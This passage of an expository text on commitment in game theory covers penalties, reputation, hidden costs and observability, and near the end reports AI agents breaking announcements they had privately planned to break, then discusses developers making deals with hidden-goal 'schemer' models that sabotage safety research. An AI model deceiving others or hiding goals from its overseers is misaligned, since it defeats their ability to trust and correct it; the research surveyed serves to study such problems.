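| 300 | fights | stays out | 10 |

The incumbent never pays a penalty large enough to make it keep its commitment, so a penalty of 300 costs it no more than one of 3.1. If the penalty is too small, the incumbent breaks the commitment, pays the penalty, and ends up worse off than if it had made no commitment. A committer that is unsure how strong its temptation will be therefore has a reason to set the penalty high. However, a high penalty hurts if an entrant comes in by mistake or if an emergency forces the committer to break the rule, as can happen with a savings plan.

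The penalty also has to be likely. If a court would enforce a penalty of 12 only one time in five, the incumbent expects to lose 2.4 by accommodating. That is less than 3, so it accommodates.

### Reputation as the penalty

Even without a contract, a committer may lose something by breaking its word, because others will stop believing it. Suppose the incumbent faces a new entrant in every period, without end, and each entrant knows how the incumbent treated the earlier ones. Entrants stay out if the incumbent has never accommodated anyone and come in if it has.

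How much this matters to the incumbent depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. If somebody enters and the incumbent fights, it gets 1 today and 10 in every later period. In today's terms this is worth

1 + 10(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

If it accommodates, it gets 4 today and 4 in every later period, which is worth 4 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Fighting is at least as good if

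6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. This is the penalty condition again. The left side is what the incumbent loses by giving up its reputation, 6 in each later period, and the right side is the temptation. In general, δ has to be at least the temptation divided by the sum of the temptation and the value of being believed, here 3/(3 + 6).

A more valuable monopoly makes the incumbent more believable when a new entrant arrives every period, although it did not in the single game. If the monopoly were worth 100 instead of 10, the incumbent would lose 96 in each later period instead of 6, and the required discount factor would fall from 1/3 to 1/33.

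The discount factor also has to allow for the chance that the business will not last. An incumbent that gives next year's profits a weight of 0.9, but has only a 35% chance of still being in the market, has an effective discount factor of 0.315, so it would accommodate. The penalty is also weaker if entrants soon forgive an accommodation. If they came in for only one period afterward, the incumbent would lose only 6δ, and δ would have to be at least 1/2 to keep it from accommodating.

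A high enough discount factor makes this reputation possible but does not guarantee it. If every entrant expects the incumbent to give way whatever its record, fighting deters nobody, so the incumbent gives way and the entrants turn out to be right. Losing a reputation is a penalty only when other parties would treat a single lapse as a sign of future behavior.

### A known last entrant

The calculation assumed that there would always be another entrant. Reinhard Selten showed what happens when everybody knows which entrant is last. In his example, retold in Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. One local competitor in each town decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide in turn, each knowing everything that has happened so far.

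In the twentieth town the chain store has no later competitor to deter, so it accommodates. The twentieth competitor therefore enters whatever happened before. Because a fight in the nineteenth town cannot deter that competitor, the chain store accommodates there as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the chain store never fights.

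Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence much more plausible than his own result. Trockel's calculation shows why. With Selten's payoffs, the chain store earns 5 in a town where nobody enters, 2 where it accommodates and 0 where it fights. Accommodating in all 20 towns earns it 40. If it fought the first seven entrants and this kept out the next nine, it would already have 45 with four towns to go. After watching seven price wars, an eighth competitor might well hesitate to rely on backward induction.

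Kreps and Wilson replied in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that Selten's argument depends on entrants being certain of the incumbent's payoffs. They assumed a small chance that the incumbent is tough, meaning it does better in the short run by fighting than by accommodating. An ordinary incumbent can then fight early entrants so that later ones will think it may be tough.

With the payoffs of the entry game, the reasoning runs backwards from the last market:

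- **One market left.** An ordinary incumbent accommodates, so the entrant stays out only if it puts the chance of toughness above 2/3.
- **Two markets left.** An ordinary incumbent would like to fight if this kept the last entrant out. If it always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, and if it never did, a fight would prove toughness and it would pay to fake one. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's estimate to exactly 2/3. If the chance of toughness is *p*, the total chance of a fight is then *p* divided by 2/3, or 1.5*p*. The entrant stays out if this is more than 2/3, which means that *p* is above 4/9.
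- ***n* markets left.** Each additional market multiplies the threshold by 2/3, so the entrant stays out if *p* is above (2/3) to the power *n*.

The threshold shrinks fast, and a slight doubt is enough to protect most of a long series of markets.

| Chance that the incumbent is tough | Entrants certain to stay out, of 20 | Entrants certain to stay out, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 95 |
| 1% | 9 | 89 |
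| 0.1% | 3 | 83 |

Kreps and Wilson also considered an incumbent that discounts the future. With these payoffs, an ordinary incumbent gives in to the first entrant if its discount factor is below 1/3. The threshold is the same in the endless game. They credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the reputation can work even if every entrant knows the incumbent is ordinary, as long as the entrants are unsure whether the others know it.

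Reputation does not always prevent fights. Kreps and Wilson studied an incumbent that repeatedly faces the same rival, when the rival may also be a firm that profits from entering even if it has to fight. Both firms then have a reputation to protect. Each keeps up a price war in the hope that the other will give up first, so both suffer losses that were meant only as a deterrent.

It also matters why some incumbents are tough. Milgrom and John Roberts, in a companion article to Kreps and Wilson's, suggested that an incumbent might be tough because it had bound itself earlier, for instance by giving its managers contracts that reward fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational incumbent would choose to bind itself this way. In their model, some incumbents can commit at the start to a plan for every market, and entrants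 observe the plan with a small chance of error.

Suppose the plan includes some fights, and consider the last market where it calls for one. An incumbent with no binding follows the plan in all the earlier markets, so its record doesn't show whether it is bound, and then doesn't fight in this one. The entrant also learns nothing from observing the plan, because it already expects a particular plan and attributes any surprise to error. It therefore still thinks a fight is as unlikely as it was at the start, and enters. Since the planned fight deters nobody, no incumbent would have bound itself to it. Adolph and Wolfstetter conclude that entry occurs in every market and nobody fights, as in Selten's analysis. They exclude plans that leave some responses to chance, and acknowledge that allowing them might bring back other equilibria.

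This argument does not apply to Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent, which fights even when fighting deters nobody. A reputation for keeping to a rule is therefore better founded if some committers prefer to keep the rule than if all of them would have to choose to be bound, at some loss to themselves.

Trockel tried to justify deterrence without assuming any doubt about payoffs. He argued that the chain store could just as well decide how to respond before learning whether the competitor had entered, since its decision makes no difference if the competitor stays out. In this version of the game, the competitor moves without knowing what the chain store has decided, and "stay out, fight" passes the test it failed before. When the game is repeated over 20 towns, the chain store can build a reputation for fighting. But Selten's objection was that the chain store would reconsider once the competitor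 had entered, and Trockel's version leaves out that chance to reconsider.

### When only the committer knows the cost

A penalty above 3 kept the entrant out because the entrant knew about it. Some committers would lose a great deal by breaking their word but cannot prove it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, concludes that they gain nothing from having so much to lose, and get the same terms as a committer with the least to lose that the other side thinks possible.

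Li's main example is a loan. A borrower, whom Li calls the issuer, offers an interest rate *r*, and an investor decides how much to invest, *i*. The money brings the issuer a gain of 2*i*, and she owes the investor *i* + *ri*. If she does not repay, a court takes her endowment, property worth θ, and gives it to the investor. She therefore repays only if the endowment is worth at least what she owes. Losing the endowment is the penalty for breaking the binding, and keeping the money she owes is the temptation to break it.

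Investing an amount *i* costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2. If he is sure of repayment at interest rate *r*, his profit is *ri* − *i*²/2, which is highest when *i* = *r*. The issuer then earns *r* − *r*², which is highest when *r* = 1/2. At that rate he invests 1/2 and she owes 0.75, so her offer is credible only if her endowment is worth at least 0.75. An issuer with a smaller endowment has to offer a lower rate, which attracts less money and leaves her owing less.

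| | Endowment known to be 0.75 or more | Endowment known to be 0.3125 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Investment | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Amount owed | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Issuer earns | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Investor earns | 0.125 | 0.031 |

If the weaker issuer offered 1/2 anyway, an investor who knew her endowment would invest only about 0.21, the most she would repay at that rate, and she would earn about 0.10.

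Now suppose only the issuer knows whether her endowment is 0.75 (strong) or 0.3125 (weak). If each kind made its offer in the table, a weak issuer would gain by copying the strong one's offer. The investor would think she was strong and invest 1/2. She would then default and lose her endowment, for a net gain of 1 − 0.3125 = 0.6875, more than the 0.1875 she could earn honestly. So the investor cannot tell the two kinds apart by the rates they offer.

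Strong and weak issuers might both offer a high rate that only strong issuers repay. Suppose 95% of issuers are strong and every issuer offers a rate of 1/2. The investor allows for some defaults and invests 0.425. A strong issuer repays and earns 0.2125, a weak one defaults and earns 0.5375, and the investor earns about 0.106 on average. All three do better than on the weak issuer's terms. This is an equilibrium if the investor assumes that any issuer who offers a different rate is weak.

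Li rules it out with the Intuitive Criterion, a test that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987 for beliefs about unexpected moves. Under this test, an investor who receives an unexpected offer should rule out any type of issuer that would lose by making it no matter what the investor believed, as long as some other type could gain.

If an issuer unexpectedly offered a rate of 0.4, the investor would invest at most 0.4. A weak issuer who defaulted on this amount would keep 0.8 − 0.3125 = 0.4875, less than the 0.5375 she already gets. A strong issuer who convinced the investor that she would repay would earn 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24, more than her current 0.2125. Only a strong issuer could gain from the offer, so the investor should trust it. Strong issuers will therefore make the offer, and the arrangement cannot last.

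The trick works because an issuer who will default never pays the interest, so she cares only about how much money she raises. An issuer who intends to repay will accept slightly less money in exchange for a lower rate. Li shows that whenever some issuers would repay a contract and others would default on it, a cheaper contract exists that appeals only to those who would repay.

This leaves only contracts that even the weakest issuer would repay, and the best of these for an issuer is the weak issuer's own offer of 1/4. A strong issuer cannot do better in the same way. If she offered 0.3, a trusting investor would invest 0.3 and she would earn 0.21, up from 0.1875. But a weak issuer would also gain from making that offer, since she could default and keep 0.2875, so the investor has no reason to rule out a weak issuer.

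The share of weak issuers does not affect the result, so one in a thousand is enough to hold everybody to the weak issuer's terms. In Kreps and Wilson's model, by contrast, one tough incumbent in a thousand can protect all the ordinary ones for most of a long game. Li's result depends on the Intuitive Criterion. Without it, the model has many equilibria, and some, like the one at 1/2, are better for everybody. The result may not hold if real investors don't read a surprising offer as carefully as the criterion assumes.

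Li extends the argument to government agencies that promise to pay suppliers for high-quality work and face a statutory penalty if they don't pay. If suppliers cannot tell how severe an agency's penalty would be, even the agency facing the largest penalty gets the same terms as the one facing the smallest. This version covers only equilibria in which the supplier does not randomize its quality. In another extension, the investor can refuse to deal. If the weakest issuer's terms are worth less to an issuer than no deal, the market shuts down, even for issuers who could have borrowed if the investor had known their endowments.

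The entrant in the entry game seemed less demanding, since it stayed out even if it thought the binding would fail three times in ten. This is because the incumbent's undertaking had fixed terms, whereas Li's issuer can vary the interest rate. Once strong issuers can use the rate to set themselves apart, an arrangement based on average reliability does not last.

Li's result means that information improves such a market only if it rules out the worst case. An auditor who raised the investor's confidence that the issuer was strong from 50% to 99% would change nothing, but a certificate proving that the issuer's endowment was at least 0.75 would let her offer 1/2. Li applies this to credit ratings. If each extra grade adds to the cost of a rating system, the best system can sort issuers into ordered bands, and every issuer in a band, even the strongest, borrows on the terms of the weakest issuer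 the band could contain.

Models of repeated relationships lead to the opposite conclusion. Li cites work by Marina Halac, by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek, and by Matthias Fahn and Nicolas Klein, in which a committer's private information does shape the best contract. In those models, the committer keeps its promises because it wants the relationship to continue. They also use the equilibrium that is best for the committer or that leaves no way to make everybody better off, whereas the Intuitive Criterion selects the one that every kind of issuer likes least. Li thinks either difference could explain the disagreement. So the theorem applies most directly to a single deal between strangers, and a committer has a better chance of benefiting from a hidden cost if the two sides will deal with each other again.

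### Announcements that cost nothing to break

An announcement that can be broken without penalty is the opposite extreme from a penalty of 300. In theory, it should bind nobody who is tempted to break it. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave in this situation, using the language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude-Opus-4.6 from Anthropic and Llama-4-Maverick from Meta.

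Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan, including what it would do and say. The agents then announced their moves publicly, one after another, before choosing their real moves in private. Afterwards they saw everything the others had announced and done, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty apart from what the others might think. The instructions told the agents to maximise their payoffs and did not tell them to keep their word.

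One of the six games was the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everybody orders the cheap dish, each gains 3, and if everybody orders the expensive one, each gains 2. But switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill. The temptation is therefore 3.8 whatever the others order, and the penalty is zero.

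The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

| Game | The problem facing the group | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Sharing the bill rewards expensive orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | The lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
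| Volunteer's dilemma | Somebody must give up a gain or everybody loses | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | A token put in the pool returns less than a token to its owner | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everybody's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was reliable or unreliable in every game. GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.6 broke their word least in the weakest-link game, where an agent has little reason to do so. If all five agents have promised the highest effort, one that does a unit less saves 2 but loses 3. The incentive to break a promise doesn't explain all the results, though, since Llama-4-Maverick kept most of its announcements about fishing but broke nearly all of those about the restaurant and the bar.

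Most of the broken announcements in the worst cases were planned. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in the diner's dilemma, or Llama-4-Maverick broke one in either that game or the bar game, the model's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues warn that these plans are generated text and may not reflect how the models make their choices.

Agents did not always break their announcements to exploit others. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama-4-Maverick agents typically announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each on average. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each.

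More honesty did not always mean more cooperation. In the public-goods game, each agent gets 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everybody contributes everything. GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.6 both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. Average payoffs for Claude-Opus-4.6 rose from 5 to 6.07, so its agents had begun to contribute. Average payoffs for GPT-5.2 ended at 5.03, which means its agents had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would keep their tokens.

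Shi and colleagues also grouped four GPT-5.2 agents with one Claude-Opus-4.6 agent, and the other way round. In the first round, nearly all the agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. As the agents became predictable, their trust ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but they all still earned 2.

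A single Llama-4-Maverick agent did badly among four agents of another model. When it announced first, it earned an average of 0.82 among GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among Claude-Opus-4.6 agents, which earned 2.62 each. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama-4-Maverick seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, while the other two models treated announcements as non-binding.

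The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Llama-4-Maverick also ordered the cheap dish among copies of itself, after they had all announced the expensive one, so some of its losses may come from a habit of ordering cheaply. Among the Claude-Opus-4.6 agents, its orders matched their announcements 55% of the time, while their orders matched its announcements 80% of the time. One would not expect this if Llama-4-Maverick were the trusting one. When two Llama-4-Maverick agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama-4-Maverick agents came out ahead by 2.85. Still, the payoff gaps show that someone who combines models from different developers cannot assume an announcement will affect them all in the same way.

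In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested nine models on the same six games, each played once. They assigned the announcements so that every model had the same opportunities to deviate. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and the rate hardly changed with group size. Most of the models usually explained their move without acknowledging that they were breaking a promise. This may be partly because the promise was not their own. In the repeated games, where the agents chose their announcements, they often planned in advance to act differently.

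Shi and colleagues caution against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems, and leave testing penalties for breaking an announcement to future work. In the diner's dilemma, a fine of 4 for ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one would exceed the temptation of 3.8. But an agent could avoid the fine by announcing the expensive dish, as the GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.6 agents learned to do with no fine in place. The fine would make a promise to order the cheap dish believable, but the agents would still need a reason to make that promise.

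## Whether the other party can see the binding

Li's issuers gain nothing from an endowment that investors cannot verify, and a binding that nobody can see has a similar weakness. The incumbent's plant deters an entrant that sees it, because the plant makes fighting entry the incumbent's best response. If the entrant can't see whether the plant exists, its decision can't depend on it. The incumbent then earns less with the plant whether the entrant stays out (8 rather than 10) or enters (3 rather than 4). So the incumbent doesn't build the plant, and the entrant, expecting this, enters. If the incumbent built the plant anyway, it would be committed to fighting, but the entrant would still enter and the incumbent would earn 3.

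### Bagwell's example

Complete secrecy is unusual, since rivals pick up rumours and read the trade press. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when the other party sees the committer's move almost perfectly. In his example, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader can expand output or keep it at the ordinary level, and the follower can give way by producing less or stand firm. Turocy (2016) gives the payoffs in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff comes first.

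| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader does not expand | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more by not expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower prefers to give way if the leader has expanded and to stand firm if it hasn't. If they choose at the same time, the leader therefore doesn't expand, the follower stands firm and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader expands, the follower gives way and the leader gets 5.

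Now suppose the follower learns of the leader's move from a report that is right 99 times in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it treats any report to the contrary as an error and gives way regardless. The leader can then skip the expansion and collect 6 instead of 5, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If the follower is instead certain that the leader won't expand, it dismisses any report of expansion and stands firm, so the leader has no reason to expand. This second case is the only equilibrium in which neither firm leaves its move to chance (a pure-strategy equilibrium). The same argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

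*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives the general result. If the follower always has a single best reply, the game with noise has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves. So noise does this damage only when the leader would gain by secretly going without the binding. The incumbent would gain by secretly going without the plant, because it would save the 2 that the plant costs. Its contract with the bank costs it nothing while the entrant stays out, so the contract can still work as a commitment when the entrant sees it imperfectly, just as it can when it is secret.

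### Giving the follower a reason to watch

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses between moves with fixed probabilities. Suppose the leader expands 99% of the time and the report is still right 99% of the time. If the report is that the leader has not expanded, either the leader expanded and the report is wrong (probability 0.99 × 0.01), or the leader didn't expand and the report is right (probability 0.01 × 0.99). The two are equally likely, and at even odds the follower does equally well by giving way or standing firm.

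In equilibrium it gives way after 49% of such reports, and always after a report of expansion. The leader then averages 4.99 whether it expands or not, so it is content to mix. More generally, if the report is wrong with probability ε, the leader expands with probability 1 − ε, and the follower gives way after a report of no expansion with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

| Accuracy of the report | Leader expands | Follower gives way after a report of no expansion | Leader's average payoff |
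|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

As the noise disappears, the leader's payoff approaches the 5 it would get if its commitment were fully visible. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium requires reports that are at least 75% accurate. With less accurate reports, the leader's payoff returns to 4.

The leader's occasional lapses keep the follower paying attention to reports, even if the lapses aren't deliberate. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) cites a 1996 paper by Adolph which found that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their plans. For example, suppose a leader that means to expand fails to do so 2% of the time, and reports are wrong 1% of the time. A report of no expansion is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so the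 follower stands firm when it gets one. This gives the leader a good reason to expand.

The mixed equilibrium exists alongside Bagwell's, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one with commitment. Oechssler and Schlag instead studied populations of players who gradually adopt strategies that do well. Of the learning processes they compared, only one always led to commitment when there was noise, and they thought it assumed unrealistically well-informed players. The others could all settle on the outcome without commitment, and often had to. Once followers ignore reports, a leader only loses by expanding, so followers keep ignoring them. In one family of processes, with rare random experiments, the outcome without commitment prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, or 100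 for a 1% error rate.

Noise in what followers observe can still do harm when there are more leaders and followers, but it seldom destroys every outcome that rests on commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

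### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their game had the same structure as his. A leader earned 4.80 German marks by committing if the follower gave way, and 3.20 marks by not committing if the follower stood firm. In the versions with noise, each leader put a written decision in an envelope and then drew one of 100 chips, whose number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or the opposite one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Players kept their roles and never met the same opponent twice.

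Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers playing five rounds. The table shows the share of leaders who committed.

| Accuracy of the signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| 99% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 90% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 70% |

In the first round, Bagwell's prediction did fairly well when the noise was easy to notice. When the signal was 90% accurate, half the pairs ended up at the outcome without commitment, compared with a quarter when it was perfect. But leaders committed more often as they gained experience. In another session that Huck and Müller ran at 90% accuracy, three of the 11 leaders committed in the first of ten rounds, ten in the second, six in the third, and nine in each of the last three.

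Oddly, leaders with a perfect signal committed less often by the end than those with a 99% signal. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, because the game without noise was so simple that some students seemed to try the other move for variety. An earlier encounter with a follower who had not given in to commitment could explain only 3 of the 23 decisions not to commit in that version.

The leaders' choices in the final rounds are statistically compatible with the mixed equilibrium, which predicts commitment rates of 99% and 90%. The groups were small, though, and the followers saw too few signals of no commitment to test the other half of the prediction properly. The followers' behaviour also fits a simpler explanation, that they took the signal at face value. They stood firm after only 16 of the 212 signals that the leader had committed.

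If believing the signal was a mistake, it was a cheap one. Against a leader who always commits, a follower who believes a 99% signal loses 1.60 marks once in a hundred rounds, or less than two pfennigs a round. Five or ten rounds would hardly teach anyone to stop. When followers believe a 90% signal, a leader averages 4.48 marks by committing and 3.52 by not, so leaders soon learn to commit. Commitment survived the noise in this experiment because the followers were less sure of the leaders' moves than Bagwell's equilibrium requires.

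### When looking costs something

The other party may be able to see the binding perfectly, but only by paying, for instance to hire an inspector. If the follower in Bagwell's example is certain of what the leader will do, it won't pay even 0.01 to check, and a leader that knows the follower won't check doesn't expand. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) reports that Várdy proved this in 2004 for games with a limited number of moves. Commitment has no value in any pure-strategy equilibrium, but mixed strategies can restore its value if the cost of checking is low enough.

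If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, the leader fails to expand one time in a hundred. Catching a failure raises the follower's payoff from 3 to 4, so a 1% chance of catching one exactly offsets the loss from looking. The follower looks half the time and otherwise gives way. A leader that doesn't expand then gets 6 if the follower doesn't look and 4 if it does, an average of 5, the same as it gets by expanding. The leader therefore gets the full value of its commitment even though the follower looks only half the time.

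Morgan and Várdy's own result is more pessimistic. They studied contests in which two sides spend money to win a prize and the second side can pay to see how much the first has spent. For example, two lobbying groups might each have a chance of winning equal to their share of the total spending, with winning worth 120 to the favourite and 80 to the underdog.

| | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's expected gain |
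|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 28.8 | 19.2 | 60% | 43.2 |
| Favourite moves first, in full view | 45 | 15 | 75% | 45 |

The favourite discourages the underdog and gains 1.8 by spending heavily in full view. But if the underdog has to pay anything to see the favourite's spending, and confidently expects it to be 45, it will save the fee and spend 15. The favourite would then do better by quietly cutting its spending to about 27, for an expected gain of about 50. The underdog anticipates this, and both return to the spending in the first row.

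Unlike Bagwell's leader, the favourite can't preserve the value of commitment by randomizing its spending. It would randomize only between levels of spending that it considered equally good, but in these contests it has a single best level for any belief about the underdog. The underdog can work out that level without paying to look, so commitment has no value in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small the fee.

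The result changes if the second side can pay to see how well the first side did instead of how hard it tried. Morgan and Várdy call this a tournament and give the example of a long jumper who can see how far a rival has jumped. Luck affects the distance, so seeing it is worth a small fee even if the rival's effort is predictable. The rival's effort then influences the second jumper, and commitment keeps its full value as long as the fee is small.

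Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the negative result to many standard models of competition, but also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, argue that real followers almost always have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. This doubt gives them a reason to look at what the leader has done, so commitment can still benefit the leader.

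They also consider a leader that doesn't know whether its follower can see its move. Some followers get a free and perfect view, and the rest see nothing. Their method can be applied to Bagwell's payoffs. If the follower gives way unless it sees that the leader hasn't expanded, a leader that doesn't expand gets 4 from a follower that can see and 6 from one that can't. Expanding gets it 5, so it does at least as well by expanding if at least half of all followers can see. A committer may therefore gain more by giving some of its audience a free and perfect view than by giving everyone a slightly blurred one.

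### When the committer controls the evidence

Bagwell's follower receives honest reports with occasional errors. Someone whose only source of information is the committer is much worse off, and AI models are in roughly this position when their developers make them promises. The developer chooses the training data and can control most of what a model reads afterwards. It also routinely tests models on invented situations, so a promise may be part of a test.

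*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why a developer might want to make such promises. A model might hide goals that its developer didn't intend, yet be too weak to seize power. The developer could offer to pay it to reveal those goals, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. The payment might be a donation to a cause the model favours, or computing power for its own use. The post calls credible commitment the fundamental bottleneck for these deals.

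A model that admits to having the wrong goals may be withdrawn from service and may never receive the payment. If the model loses 1 unit of value by accepting an offer and only one such offer in ten is sincere, the payment must be worth more than 10 for the model to gain on average. A developer can make up for some doubt by offering more, but according to the post, very high offers may be harder to believe.

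Lukas Finnveden sets out three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. One is a rule against faking the kinds of offer a developer may later want to make in earnest. Fewer fake offers would make any given offer more likely to be real. Researchers could still use other deceptive tests, such as giving a model a false opportunity to misbehave, but Finnveden admits it is hard to say which scenarios are too similar to a real offer. In one experiment, for example, researchers offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept their main promises, but their prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model. Finnveden thinks such an offer should come with a warning that only the specific commitments are guaranteed.

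His second remedy is a reserved phrase that developers would use only when telling the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops this idea into detailed rules for an imaginary company, with "honesty tags" in place of the phrase. The company promises not to intentionally deceive a model in any text between the tags. Only designated administrators can use the tags, and filters remove them from user input. Staff log every use, and a compliance officer reviews the logs and publishes a report each quarter.

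The draft allows two exceptions. Falsehoods may appear between the tags in a model's initial training text, because that text should include real discussions of the policy. The company may also lie between the tags when testing a model that has to withstand any possible input, if it can't filter out the tags and has trained that model not to trust them. One reader of *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single defector could ruin the scheme, and the reply was that companies would filter out the phrase. But filters don't stop a dishonest administrator.

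The tags help only if the model knows the policy, and this requirement interferes with some research. Scientists sometimes want to see how a model behaves when it believes that it is human or that a reckless company made it. Forethought would allow these experiments but would bar the company from making deceptive offers of cooperation to a model that didn't know the policy.

Finnveden's third remedy is to compensate models later for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. A model that believed it would be compensated could treat a doubtful offer more or less as if it were sincere. Forethought's draft would have the company keep the models and records needed to work out what it owes. But the draft describes compensation only as a broad intention, because the details are unsettled.

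All three remedies depend on convincing the model that the policy exists. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic method that would let a language model verify a secret key without outside tools, and the developer could tamper with those tools. He relies on publicity instead. If a company announces a policy and people argue about it online, their arguments will end up in the training data of later models. A sufficiently capable model might recognise that the discussion is genuine and would have been hard to fake. Forethought accepts that a company could still try to fake it. Its draft forbids the company to remove evidence of violations from the training data, but the model has no independent way to check that promise either.

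An outsider could also guarantee the payment. AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't sue a company that breaks its word. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The company signs contracts with several people whom the model trusts. Each person publicly recommends that AI systems work for the company, and the company owes each of them the payment if the model does its part. They separately promise the model that they will spend the money as it asks. A court could enforce the contracts but not the promises to the model. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests instead a foundation whose trustees would represent the model's interests.

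The model is not a party to these contracts, so the company and a guarantor could agree to cancel one without its consent, just as the young Russian and his wife could have revoked his gift without asking the peasants. Using several guarantors reduces the damage any one of them could do. In a comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo says that credibility will probably come mostly from the guarantors' habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

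| Remedy | What the model has to trust | What people can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| No fake offers | Staff obey the rule, and it covers this offer | The company can change the rule or interpret it narrowly |
| Honesty tags | The filters work and the administrators are honest | The company can change the policy, unless it has fixed some parts |
| Later compensation | The company will be able and willing to pay | The company can decide not to pay, since it has stated only an intention |
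| Outside guarantors | The guarantors are real and will keep their word | The company and a guarantor can cancel their contract |

Forethought recommends that any real policy state how firmly the company is committed to each part and what it would take to change that part. It also suggests that the company could sign a contract to pay penalties for violations. Even so, a model learns about the policy from training data that ends on a certain date. If the company weakened the policy after that date, the model would keep relying on the old version unless someone told it or it could find out for itself.

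A reader of Nardo's proposal raised the same difficulty about the contracts, which a company could fake along with everything else the model sees. Nardo agreed and had no clever solution, but thought the problem would be smaller for a model that can browse the internet and talk to people freely. A company could easily forge an email from a guarantor, but a video call would be harder. That freedom would also make it harder for the developer to monitor whether the model was keeping its side of the deal.

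## Whether the binding hides a way out

A binding can be visible to everyone, carry a heavy penalty for breaking it and be impossible for outsiders to lift, and still fail because the committer has kept a way out that the other party doesn't know about. The other party can guard against this by inspecting the binding before relying on it. Inspection works best when they can read everything that will determine what the committer does, and game theorists have studied this ideal case with computer programs.

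### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

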